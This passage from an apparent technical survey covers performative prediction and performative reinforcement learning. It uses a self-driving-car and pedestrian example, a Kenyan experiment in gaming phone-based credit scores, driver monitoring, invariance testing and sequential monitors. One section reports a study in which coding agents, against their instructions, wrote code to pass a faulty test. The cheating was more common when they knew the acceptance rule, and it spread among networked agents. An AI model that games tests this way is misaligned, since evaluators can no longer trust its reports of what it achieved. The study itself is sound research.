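*P_π′*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) − *P_π*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_*b* [*β_π′*(*b* | *s*) − *β_π*(*b* | *s*)] *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*).

The dynamics therefore differ only if the other agents change what they do and their actions affect the next state. For example, if pedestrians cross a road by footbridge, their growing bolder doesn't affect the cars. The formula also implies that the absolute change in the transition probabilities, summed over all next states, is at most the absolute change in the response rule, summed over all the other agents' actions.

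If the other agents don't adapt, *β* has no subscript and the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that agents with fixed policies are effectively part of the environment, and that the difficulty starts when they learn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because the others keep updating theirs. Some of this change is exogenous drift. For example, a competitor's pricing software that retrains on its own customers would have changed anyway. Only the part of the change that depends on *π* belongs in the subscript.

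### A pedestrian example

Suppose pedestrians at an unmarked crossing have learned how often self-driving cars stop for them. If the cars yield with probability *p*, a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1 + 0.6*p*. Pedestrians decide based on the cars' reputation, before they can tell what the approaching car will do.

A company fits a world model to data from cars that yield 20 per cent of the time. Pedestrians step out in 22 per cent of encounters, and the model reproduces this rate exactly. The company then designs a car that yields 90 per cent of the time, and uses the model to estimate the fraction of encounters in which a pedestrian steps out and the car does not yield. The estimate is 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.022. But pedestrians respond to the new car by stepping out in 64 per cent of encounters, so the true fraction is 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064, almost three times as high.

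| Cars yield with probability | Stepping out, model | Stepping out, true | Stepping out and car does not yield, model | Stepping out and car does not yield, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.132 | 0.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.022 | 0.064 |

The courteous car still has fewer dangerous encounters than the old one, but the reduction is less than threefold, compared with the eightfold reduction the model predicts. A car that yields 40 per cent of the time has more dangerous encounters than the old one, although the model predicts fewer. Any yielding rate between 20 and about 63 per cent produces more dangerous encounters than the original policy.

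Knowing a limit on the response would have helped the company. If it had known that the stepping-out rate changes by at most 0.6 times the change in *p*, it could have concluded that the rate at *p* = 0.9 was at most 0.64, and planned for 0.064.

### Responding to an action or to a policy

Now suppose pedestrians ignore reputation and watch the approaching car. They step out with probability 0.7 if it is slowing down to yield and 0.1 if it is not. Over all encounters they step out with probability 0.7*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which equals 0.1 + 0.6*p*, as before. A company that recorded only how often pedestrians step out could not tell these pedestrians from those who rely on reputation, whatever policy it tried.

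The difference appears once the company records what the car did. Pedestrians who watch the car respond to its action, and the original data cover both actions because the cars yielded in a fifth of encounters. A world model that conditions on the action therefore learns that pedestrians step out at a rate of 0.7 when the car yields and 0.1 when it does not. These rates still hold for the courteous car, so the model correctly predicts that in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of encounters a pedestrian will step out in front of a car that does not yield.

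Pedestrians who rely on reputation respond to the policy. In the data on these pedestrians, the stepping-out rate is 0.22 whether or not the car yielded. The world model correctly learns that the individual car's action doesn't affect them, but a designer who relies on the model wrongly concludes that yielding more often won't affect them either.

The same distinction applies to predictions about people. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If a student's chances depend only on that student's own score and the help it brings, recording the score is enough, as recording the interest rate was for the bank. But a school has a limited budget, so help for one student can mean less for another. A student's outcome then depends on how the model scores all the students.

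Agents can also respond to a policy before the system acts. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a result by Bell and colleagues about environments of this type. Agents that learn a value for each action can converge only to a policy that chooses the best actions given that the policy is in use, so they may miss the optimal policy. In the two-action example, the optimal policy plays A a quarter of the time, but these agents cannot converge to it because A looks worse than B while that policy is in use.

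### Adding the other agents to the state

Arguably, the dynamics never depended on the policy, because pedestrians act on what they remember about cars, and those memories should be part of the state. Let *q* be a pedestrian's estimate of how often cars yield. The probability of stepping out is then 0.1 + 0.6*q* under any policy, and the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process again. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues generalize this idea by describing each of the other agents with a policy-generating function, which maps everything the agent has observed so far to its current policy. If the state included all the observations, and the functions were known and fixed, an environment with learning agents would have fixed dynamics.

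The mathematics is right, but the company cannot observe *q*. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that an agent's observations may be private, in which case others can only infer them from their own. The company also does not know the function that turns memories into behaviour, or how much each person knows about *π*. One pedestrian may have read about the new software while another has seen a single car stop. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the less agents know about each other's policies, the more unstable the environment appears to each of them.

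Even if the company could measure *q*, it would lack the data it needs. After years of cars that yield 20 per cent of the time, nearly all pedestrians have a *q* close to 0.2, and the company needs to know what they do when *q* is 0.9. Adding *q* to the state replaces a wrong transition probability with a set of states for which the company has no data, and pedestrians cannot reach those states under the old policy. The larger state is still useful because it suggests where to find relevant data. Visitors from a city where cars yield more often arrive with a higher *q*, and their behaviour is evidence about how local people would respond.

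Treating each deployment as a single action also restores fixed dynamics, at a coarser level. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that performative prediction then becomes a decision process with models as the actions and the distribution map as the transition function. This process yields much less data, because a company that has deployed ten policies has observed only ten transitions, even if its cars recorded millions of encounters.

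### Responses that take time

The distribution map gives the data that results from deploying a model once people have finished adjusting to it, but not how long they take to adjust. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a new score works.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, model the adjustment itself. If *d* is the current distribution of the data, deploying *θ* produces a new distribution Tr(*d*; *θ*), which depends on both. In one version, a share *δ* of the old distribution gives way to *D*(*θ*) in every period:

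Tr(*d*; *θ*) = (1 − *δ*)*d* + *δD*(*θ*).

Suppose pedestrians adjust in this way with *δ* = 0.25 per month after the courteous car replaces the old one. The stepping-out rate rises from 0.22 to 0.325 in the first month, then to 0.404, 0.463 and 0.507 in the next three, and eventually approaches 0.64. If the regulator requires that a pedestrian steps out and the car fails to yield in at most 5 per cent of encounters, the car passes a three-month trial but exceeds the limit in the fourth month.

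Another version from Brown and colleagues represents unequal access to information by having the first group respond to the current model, the next to the model before it, and so on. Their general framework even allows the data to alternate between two distributions while the model stays the same. They exclude this by assuming that the new distribution depends weakly enough on the old one that repeatedly deploying one model leads to a single resting point. Memory also makes retraining harder. In one of their examples, retraining fails to settle at a level of sensitivity where it would settle if people responded at once.

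*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to sequential decisions. In round *t*, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the deployed policy and on the previous round's transition probabilities and rewards. Under the paper's assumptions, deploying *π* in every round makes the environment converge to a limit *M*(*π*). Until then, the policy alone does not determine the dynamics. For example, pedestrians in two cities with identical cars today can behave differently if one city had more aggressive cars last year. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) goes furthest, letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models.

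### What performative reinforcement learning can compute

Most of the available methods look for a performatively stable policy by retraining. They find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, and repeat this in the environment that results. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the transitions and rewards change smoothly enough with the policy and the objective includes a strong enough penalty against concentrating on a few states and actions. With two states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition sensitivity of 0.01, the theorem requires a penalty weight above about 34,000. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the penalty would determine the policy almost by itself. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so retraining may also converge with a smaller penalty.

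Later work relaxes parts of this setting. Mandal and Radanović extend the result to environments with very many states, if rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allow an adversary to corrupt a fraction of the data, which adds an error that grows with the square root of that fraction. For gradual responses, Rank and colleagues combine data from several deployments and give more weight to recent ones. In their simulations, this reached a stable policy faster than using each deployment's data separately.

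A stable policy can still be worse than another policy, as the two-action example shows. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first method that reaches the performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. The method estimates which way to adjust the policy by comparing the performative values of slightly different policies. The proof requires smooth responses, a minimum frequency of visits to every state, and a penalty term strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Comparing the policies also requires the environment's response to each one, so the developer has to deploy them or have a simulator that includes the response.

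All these results assume limited sensitivity, which developers may be unable to check and which can fail when other agents switch abruptly from one best response to another. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture. The learner can then always approach local stability, where no alternative policy looks better when each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit it. Global stability also counts the states that the alternative would reach, and it can be impossible. In Mandal's example, the agent has to survive several stages in a row, and one of two actions is safer at every stage. The safer action depends on the deployed policy, and the environment always changes so that this policy does worse. Every mixture in this environment falls short of global stability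 by a margin that no amount of training removes.

A learner can get close to global stability if all the environments that policies can bring about lie within a fixed distance *ε_P* of one reference environment. Mandal proves that the shortfall then shrinks to at most *γε_P*/(1 − *γ*)³, where *γ* is the discount factor. For *γ* = 0.9 and *ε_P* = 0.01, this bound is 9 and the best possible total reward is 10, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Mandal also proves that learners with a limited number of trials cannot avoid some shortfall, but the proven minimum for the same values is only about 0.01. The true figure could lie anywhere between these two bounds.

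Even global stability compares the deployed policies with alternatives only in the environments that the deployed policies produce, so it leaves out how other agents would respond to an alternative. In Mandal's model of learning from experience, the learner observes *M*(*π*) only for policies it has deployed.

Researchers have therefore tested these methods on invented responses. Mandal and colleagues used a grid world in which a second agent follows a programmed response function. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. They say that such a dataset would cover only the deployed models and would limit later researchers to the same type of model, and that collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical.

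## How strongly people and AI systems have been seen to respond

Even without a complete distribution map, several experiments have measured how people change their behavior when they face one rule instead of another. The most detailed was in Nairobi, where Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imitated the apps that lend money to Kenyans based on how they use their phones. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

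### Paying people in Kenya to use their phones differently

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people each week instead. In some weeks the payment did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, the app paid a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

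The responses to these single payments show how hard each behaviour is to change. Suppose the app pays *β* cents per text, and sending *d* more texts than usual costs a person ½*cd*² in money and trouble. The person then does best by sending *d* = *β*/*c* extra texts. The estimated *c* was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so paying one cent for each leads to about 29 extra texts a week but about two extra calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and people could hardly change the average length of their calls. A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th.

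In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, say, a high earner. An ordinary rule, fitted to the weeks without incentives, predicted income from calls made, texts sent and texts received. The competing "strategy-robust" rule anticipated the response. For a single behaviour, it minimizes

E[(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*))²],

where *y* is the payment the person should get, *x* is their usual behaviour and *α* is a constant. High earners tended to send fewer texts, so both rules deducted money for texting. The robust rule cut that deduction from 0.395 to 0.107 cents per text, because texting is easy to change, and kept most of the payment for calls.

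Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the two rules, and either showed them the rule's weights, with a calculator for working out their earnings, or told them only what the app was predicting. The table gives the typical error in the payments, in dollars, across all the characteristics the app predicted.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if nobody responds | 3.66 | 3.74 |
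| Predicted, if people see the rule and respond | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Observed, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When people could see the robust rule, it did 9.3 per cent worse than the hidden ordinary rule (standard error 4.2). The gap between the two rules when both were visible is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the gap could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495), as the test compared only 90 weekly observations with 74.

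People who could not see the rule mostly failed to game it. Their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5 per cent of the estimates, compared with 75.4 per cent among people who could see the rule.

The average response mattered less than the differences between people. If everybody sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could correct for it by changing the rule's constant, and the rule would predict as well as before. The rule predicts worse when some people send 30 fewer texts and others don't change, because people who are good at gaming it can then look like they have high incomes. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained differences between people out of their model, it predicted the errors of the published rules no better than the assumption that nobody responds.

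The model forecast the robust rule's error well (4.02 predicted, 4.13 observed) but the ordinary rule's error badly, which it predicted would more than double. Costs measured one behaviour at a time therefore helped to design a better rule, but they greatly overstated how badly the ordinary rule would fail. Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them, but the guesses of 171 respondents, including PhDs and research staff, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

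The percentages probably don't transfer to lending. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income in this sample, so even the ordinary rule wasn't very accurate before anyone gamed it. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so the experiment measured gaming and could not detect improvement. Participants also had help in changing their behaviour. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that the researchers used focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each behaviour and discussed such methods with every participant at enrolment. Ordinary borrowers don't get this help, although they have more time to work out how to respond.

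### How far a platform can move its users

The Kenyan experiment measured the response to particular rules. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a quantity for the largest response that a firm could cause:

*P* = max over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Each *f* is a change the firm could make to its algorithm, *z*(*u*) is the current data on user *u*, *z_f*(*u*) is what that data would be after the change, and dist measures the distance between the two. On a video platform, *z* might be the hours a viewer spends on one kind of content. Sensitivity limits the response per unit of change in the model, whereas performative power is the largest average response to any change the firm could make.

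Performative power, *P*, also limits how much a new model's loss after deployment can differ from its loss on current data. If the loss changes by at most *L* when a data point moves by one unit, the difference is at most *L* × *P*. A firm with very little performative power can therefore train and test on the data it already has.

Estimating *P* exactly would require trying every possible change, but because *P* is a maximum, the measured effect of any single change is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues use this to estimate power from existing research on display positions. Platforms put items in ordered slots, often by score, and two items with nearly the same score can land in different slots. Comparing their clicks shows the effect of the slot itself. For search advertising, this effect is 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21 per cent of the baseline, or about five extra clicks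 per thousand impressions on top of 23.

In a 2024 experiment, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random for the people who had installed it and to record what they clicked. This method needs no cooperation from the search engine and can test arrangements that the search engine has never used.

A lower bound can show that a platform has a large effect on its users, but it can't show that the effect is small, because some untested change might have a much larger one. A developer who wants to rely on old data needs to know that the effect is small. Both methods also measure only searchers' clicks. Advertisers and website owners respond to rankings too, by changing their bids or rewriting their pages, but an extension that reorders results in a few browsers gives them no reason to. Hardt and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst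 choose whose data to count, so a platform can have one performative power over viewers and another over video creators.

### Drivers under observation

Some car insurers record a customer's driving for a limited period and use the record to set the price. Lee, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, study a year-long randomized field experiment by an insurance company and a large Asian car rental firm. Drivers braked and accelerated less harshly while a monitoring device was on, and the riskier drivers changed the most. An insurer that treated the recorded behaviour as normal driving would therefore misclassify substantially more drivers than one that allowed for the change.

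How much an insurer can learn from monitoring drivers depends partly on which drivers change their behavior most. In an invented example, a cautious driver brakes hard 4 times in a hundred trips and a risky one 12 times, but when they are monitored the counts fall to 3 and 5. The gap has shrunk from 8 to 2, so a week of bad traffic can now reverse their order. If both had halved their hard braking, to 2 and 6, the insurer could have doubled the recorded counts and lost much less information about how the drivers differ.

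The drivers in that experiment did drive more gently, so their behavior improved while the effect lasted. Once the device was off, most drivers kept some of the improvement as habit, while others drove worse than before. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot study to estimate how the response varies with a driver's underlying risk, and report that using such an estimate can classify drivers better than conventional customer profiles.

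American evidence is more favourable to the insurers. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, found that drivers who opted into monitoring became 30 per cent safer while it lasted, yet their monitoring scores remained highly predictive afterwards. A score can evidently stay useful despite a large response, provided the response leaves drivers in roughly the same order. In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu also found safer driving among customers who adopted usage-based insurance, over up to 26 weeks of monitoring. But customers in both programmes chose to take part, and those who would refuse may well respond differently, so neither result is much of a guide to what would happen if an insurer monitored everyone.

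### AI agents that learn what gets accepted

Evidence on AI systems is newer and comes mostly from simulations and laboratory tasks. In Xie, Rauch and Zhang's simulations, applicants took advice from GPT models without knowing the rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what agents do when they learn how their work will be judged.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or point out the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. Of agents working alone, 7 per cent broke this rule. In teams of 4 and 16, where agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, 33 per cent (133 of 408) broke it in the first round, before the file contained anything to copy.

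Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which promised acceptance for any code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence along with an empty file, 30 of 68 (44 per cent) cheated. The tests and the prohibition were the same as before. The only change was that the agents now knew the acceptance rule, which makes this the closest parallel to the Kenyan participants who saw the weights.

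It is less clear that the agents were acting strategically. An agent might see an opportunity in the sentence, or take it as a hint that its instructor cares more about passing tests than about the prohibition. These explanations lead to different predictions about which other sentences would have the same effect, which matters to someone building a world model, but the experiment with the sentence alone can't show which is right.

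The later results are hard to explain as agents weighing gains against losses. The full series has 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. An evaluator who assumed best responses would have expected rejecting the cheat to remove the reason to copy it, but rejection gave little protection, and the habit carried over to new tasks.

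The researcher designed these coding tasks with no money at stake and no opponent, so we can't infer from them how a company's purchasing agent would adapt to another company's pricing agent. Agents that run on the same model may resemble one another more than Nairobi's phone owners do, so a small sample of them could be more informative about the rest, but only until the developer replaced the model.

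### From a trial to everyone

In the definition of performative power, *z_f*(*u*) describes user *u* after the firm has changed its algorithm for everyone. A trial on 1 per cent of users instead measures how a user responds when nearly everyone around them still faces the old rule. The two responses are equal if people respond independently of one another, but often they don't.

Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and each talks about it with ten others. Each user who faces a new rule has a 5 per cent chance of working out how to beat it, and those who do tell their ten contacts. If the company tries the rule on 1,000 users at random, only about one in ten of them talks to anyone else in the trial, and 5.5 per cent end up knowing the trick. If it applies the rule to everyone, 43 per cent do, not because users are cleverer or less honest but because all their contacts now face the rule too.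 The company could try the rule on whole towns to keep more of the conversations inside the trial, but if it serves only twenty towns, it would have only twenty observations.

Cheating spread this way among Vaid's agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Testing the agents in isolation would have missed most of the cheating.

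Björkegren and colleagues point out that if some users learn a consequential rule, it can leak to the whole market, so a lender cannot test disclosure by showing its formula to a few customers and then go back to hiding it. They could ignore this problem because nobody was going to use their rules after the experiment. They propose measuring how hard each behaviour is to change, without revealing which behaviours the rule uses, and calculating the effect of disclosure from that. In the 2025 version of their paper, they calculated a loss of 9.8 per cent from disclosing the robust rule, close to the 9.3 per cent they observed. But the same people supplied much of the data for both figures, and the calculation assumes that each person responds independently of the others.

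Full deployment also attracts people whom a trial would not include. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a man who spent months studying a phone lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. An experiment that paid an average of three or four dollars a week gave nobody a reason to do that. Björkegren and colleagues also cite research finding that, after local officials in Colombia learned a welfare programme's eligibility rule, manipulation of the rule amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. A trial that recruited only households might have left the officials out.

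Competition can also hide a response. In the market model of Hardt and colleagues, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can both have zero performative power, because users who dislike one firm's rule switch to the other instead of adapting to it. So a lender that tries a new credit score while its rivals keep the old one may see little gaming. If the rivals then adopt the same score, applicants can no longer avoid it by switching lenders, and the trial data contain no examples of how they respond in that situation.

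## Why invariance tests break down

An invariance test checks whether a mechanism stays the same across datasets, environments or periods. A company worried about how others will respond to its policy could use one to look for parts of the environment that have never changed. For example, it might find that pedestrians have treated cars the same way in every city and year on record. That finding can be correct for all the data compared and still be a poor guide to what happens under the next policy, such as when the cars run new software.

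### What the test compares

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use the test to search for causes in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their data come in groups, or environments, such as experiments under different conditions. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded variables and *S* a subset of them. The null hypothesis for *S* is

*H*₀(*S*): *P^e*(*Y* | *X_S*) is the same for every environment *e* in the data.

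If *S* contains all the direct causes of *Y*, and nothing else interferes with *Y*, invariance holds even when the causes vary a lot between environments. In one example with gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, so the test rejected invariance when *S* was empty. Once *S* included the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant. The method tests every subset and reports only the variables that appear in all the subsets it could not reject.

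In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) add a policy *π* that chooses actions and earns a reward *R*. Their null hypothesis is

*H*₀(*S*, *π*, *E*): *P^{π,e}*(*R* | *X_S*) is the same for every environment *e* in *E*.

For a world model, the corresponding hypothesis is that *P^e*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the same in every environment.

Data can test invariance only across the environments they contain, as *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) points out. A company that wants to rely on a passed test after its next deployment must also assume that something other than its policy sets the environments, that the conditioning variables capture every route by which the policy acts, that the policy varied as much in past data as it will in the next deployment, and that other agents have had time to react.

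### From past environments to the next policy

Saengkyongam and colleagues model the data with a set of equations. The environment can change the equations for the observed features *X* and the hidden variables *U*, while the policy appears only in the equation for the action *A*. The reward is *R* = *f*(*X*, *U*, *A*, noise), with the same *f* in every environment and under every policy. In their medical example, the action is a dose of the drug warfarin, the environment is the patient's continent, and the hidden variables are genetic. The equations fit this example because a new dosing rule does not change patients' genes.

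At the crossing, the hidden variable is how often pedestrians expect cars to yield, and the cars' policy sets it. When the company's cars go from yielding in 20 per cent of encounters to 90 per cent, the environment changes along with the policy. Peters and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no intervention acts on the outcome or on a hidden variable that influences it. They also exclude cycles that include the outcome, such as a company changing its software because pedestrians step out more, and pedestrians then responding to the new software. They leave open how far the method extends to general feedback.

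The premise about routes matters most when a company uses data from its old policy to test one it has not yet deployed. Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) give a general method for this in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*. They resample the old data, weighting each case by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and run an ordinary test on the resample. For the courteous car, encounters in which it yielded get a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the others get 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

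Reweighting works for pedestrians who watch the approaching car. The resample has a stepping-out rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, which is the rate the company will see after deployment. For pedestrians who go by reputation, the resampled rate stays at 0.22, although the true rate after deployment is again 0.64. Thams and colleagues note that if the assumed shift is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but for the distribution that the assumed shift produces. Here, that distribution describes a city where cars have started yielding but their reputation among pedestrians hasn't changed.

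Passing an invariance test also means little if the past policies were nearly alike. Suppose the company has data from fifty cities, in which its cars yielded between 18 and 22 per cent of the time. The stepping-out rate then ranges from 0.208 to 0.232. A test with the usual 5 per cent error rate would need about 4,700 encounters in each of the two extreme cities to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, an engineer might reasonably dismiss 2.4 points as ordinary variation between cities, although the courteous car produces a difference of 42 points. Saengkyongam and colleagues have to assume that any invariance found in the observed environments holds in all environments, which implicitly requires the observed ones to be varied enough.

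*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) calculates how this error grows as the new predictor moves further from the old one. In its simplest model, the outcome is a function of a person's features plus *α* times the deployed model's prediction for that person. If someone fits a new model to these outcomes without accounting for the predictions, and the company then deploys a different predictor, the extra squared-error loss is *α*² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If *α* is 0.5, predictions that differ by 0.1 add 0.0025 to the loss, and predictions that differ by 0.4 add 0.04, sixteen times as much. A test across similar predictors would pass because the extra loss is so small.

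A test can also pass because it was run too soon. If people again close a quarter of the remaining gap each month, the stepping-out rate after one week of the courteous car is about 0.249. With 500 encounters, the sampling error is about 1.9 points, so a test against the old rate of 0.22 would usually pass. Waiting helps, but the company doesn't know how long to wait, and the longer it waits, the more likely it is that something else has changed.

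### A new driving policy and a new school

Suppose the company releases the courteous car in the same month that a school opens near the crossing, and the stepping-out rate rises from 0.22 to 0.64. With a few hundred encounters from each month, any reasonable test rejects invariance. But the company needs to know why the rate rose before it can decide what to do.

If schoolchildren step out in 92 per cent of encounters whatever the cars do, and the log does not record age, at least three explanations fit the data equally well. The children may all come by bus, so none are among the pedestrians and the whole increase is adults responding to the cars. Children may now make up 60 per cent of pedestrians, if the adults did not respond at all. Or children may make up 30 per cent, if the adults responded, but less than in the first explanation.

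| What happened | Children among pedestrians | Adults' stepping-out rate | Overall rate now | Overall rate if the old policy returns | Rate under the new policy where no school opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 0% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| School only | 60% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Both | 30% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The third row has the form of Lee and Zrnic's blend of response and outside drift, with the share of children as the weight. One month of data gives a single number, 0.64, but the company would need to know the weight and both parts of the blend. Suppose it restores the old policy to be safe, and that policy fails to yield 80 per cent of the time. Once people have adjusted, the share of encounters in which a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that does not yield is 18 per cent if the cause was a response and 51 per cent if it was the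 school.

Recording age would solve this version of the problem. But a school also brings hurried parents and cars parked on the kerb, and the company would have to record every relevant factor before knowing which ones were relevant.

Changing the policy on a schedule that has nothing to do with schools is more reliable. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) builds a detector on this idea, because ordinary drift detectors cannot show whether a model caused the drift they find. The algorithm temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and swaps the predicted classes after a set number of cases. It then checks whether more cases of a given kind arrive while the pattern gives them the favourable prediction. A school would not open and close in time with the swaps, so it would not explain such an increase.

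On the road, swapping back to the old policy is dangerous at first, because pedestrians still expect courteous cars. On the first day they step out at a rate of 0.64 under all three accounts of the original rise, so 51 per cent of encounters are dangerous. After a month, the rate of stepping out would have fallen to about 0.535 if the cause was a response, but would still be 0.64 if the cause was the school. A company that swapped policies every few days would endanger people without learning the cause, because pedestrians' habits would barely change between swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues likewise found in simulations that longer trials made feedback easier to detect.

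### Testing while the system runs

A self-driving car's actions partly determine the situations it meets next, and its owner may check the log every morning until something looks wrong. Either of these can make an ordinary test raise false alarms far more often than its nominal rate. Sequential tests avoid this problem.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor of this type in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the world model. At each step, after the system acts but before the next state is known, the monitor assigns a payoff to every possible next state. To keep the bet fair, the average payoff must be at most 1 under every distribution the world model allows. The monitor multiplies its wealth by the payoff of the state that occurs and raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/*α*,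 where *α* is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

If the world model is right, the expected wealth never rises above 1, no matter how the system chose its actions. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about such processes, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. The proof requires only that each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far, so the environment can change over time and depend on the whole history, and the owner can check the log as often as they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same inequality for audits in which the auditor picks each test case based on earlier results. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) takes another approach to data from learning algorithms. In one of its simulations, two actions swap their effects at the last step, and the test is meant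 to detect the swap.

Suppose the world model predicts that a pedestrian at the crossing steps out with probability 0.22. A bet that returns 2 if the pedestrian steps out and 0.7 otherwise is fair, since its expected payoff of 0.22 × 2 + 0.78 × 0.7 = 0.986 does not exceed 1. A monitor that keeps placing this bet loses money while the old policy is in use. Once people have adjusted to the courteous car, the logarithm of the monitor's wealth grows by an average of 0.64 × ln 2 + 0.36 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.315 per encounter. A monitor that starts then reaches a wealth of 20, the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, after about ten encounters.

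The false-alarm guarantee still holds when a system generates its own data, and a large response can trigger an alarm quickly. But Kurečka and colleagues define a process as consistent with the model if the model is right after every history that can occur *under that process*. Ten years without an alarm under the old policy are evidence about pedestrians who have lived with that policy for up to ten years. The monitor's data include no encounters in which a pedestrian expected a courteous car, and the null hypothesis does not cover such encounters.

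The policy can also hide an error in the model of the current dynamics. Kurečka and colleagues simulate an agent on a line of cells, with a world model that puts each move's chance of success between 65 and 85 per cent. In reality there is wind, so moves to the right succeed 95 per cent of the time and moves to the left 55 per cent. One type of monitor uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75 per cent of its moves succeed, which is the middle of the model's range, and this monitor cannot detect the wind. If the agent moves left nine times out of ten, the monitor detects the wind.

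### Refitting after each alarm

People usually respond to an alarm by refitting the world model to recent data. The refitted model is almost guaranteed to pass a test on those data because it was fitted to them. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that the problem soon returns, because the refitted model changes the distribution again once it is in use.

Suppose the company again has to keep dangerous encounters to at most 5 per cent. It starts with the old policy. In each round, it waits until pedestrians have fully adjusted to the current policy, fits the stepping-out rate to the latest data, and then deploys the lowest rate of yielding that meets the limit according to the model.

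| Round | Stepping-out rate in the refitted model | Yielding rate deployed | Dangerous encounters, predicted | Dangerous encounters, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
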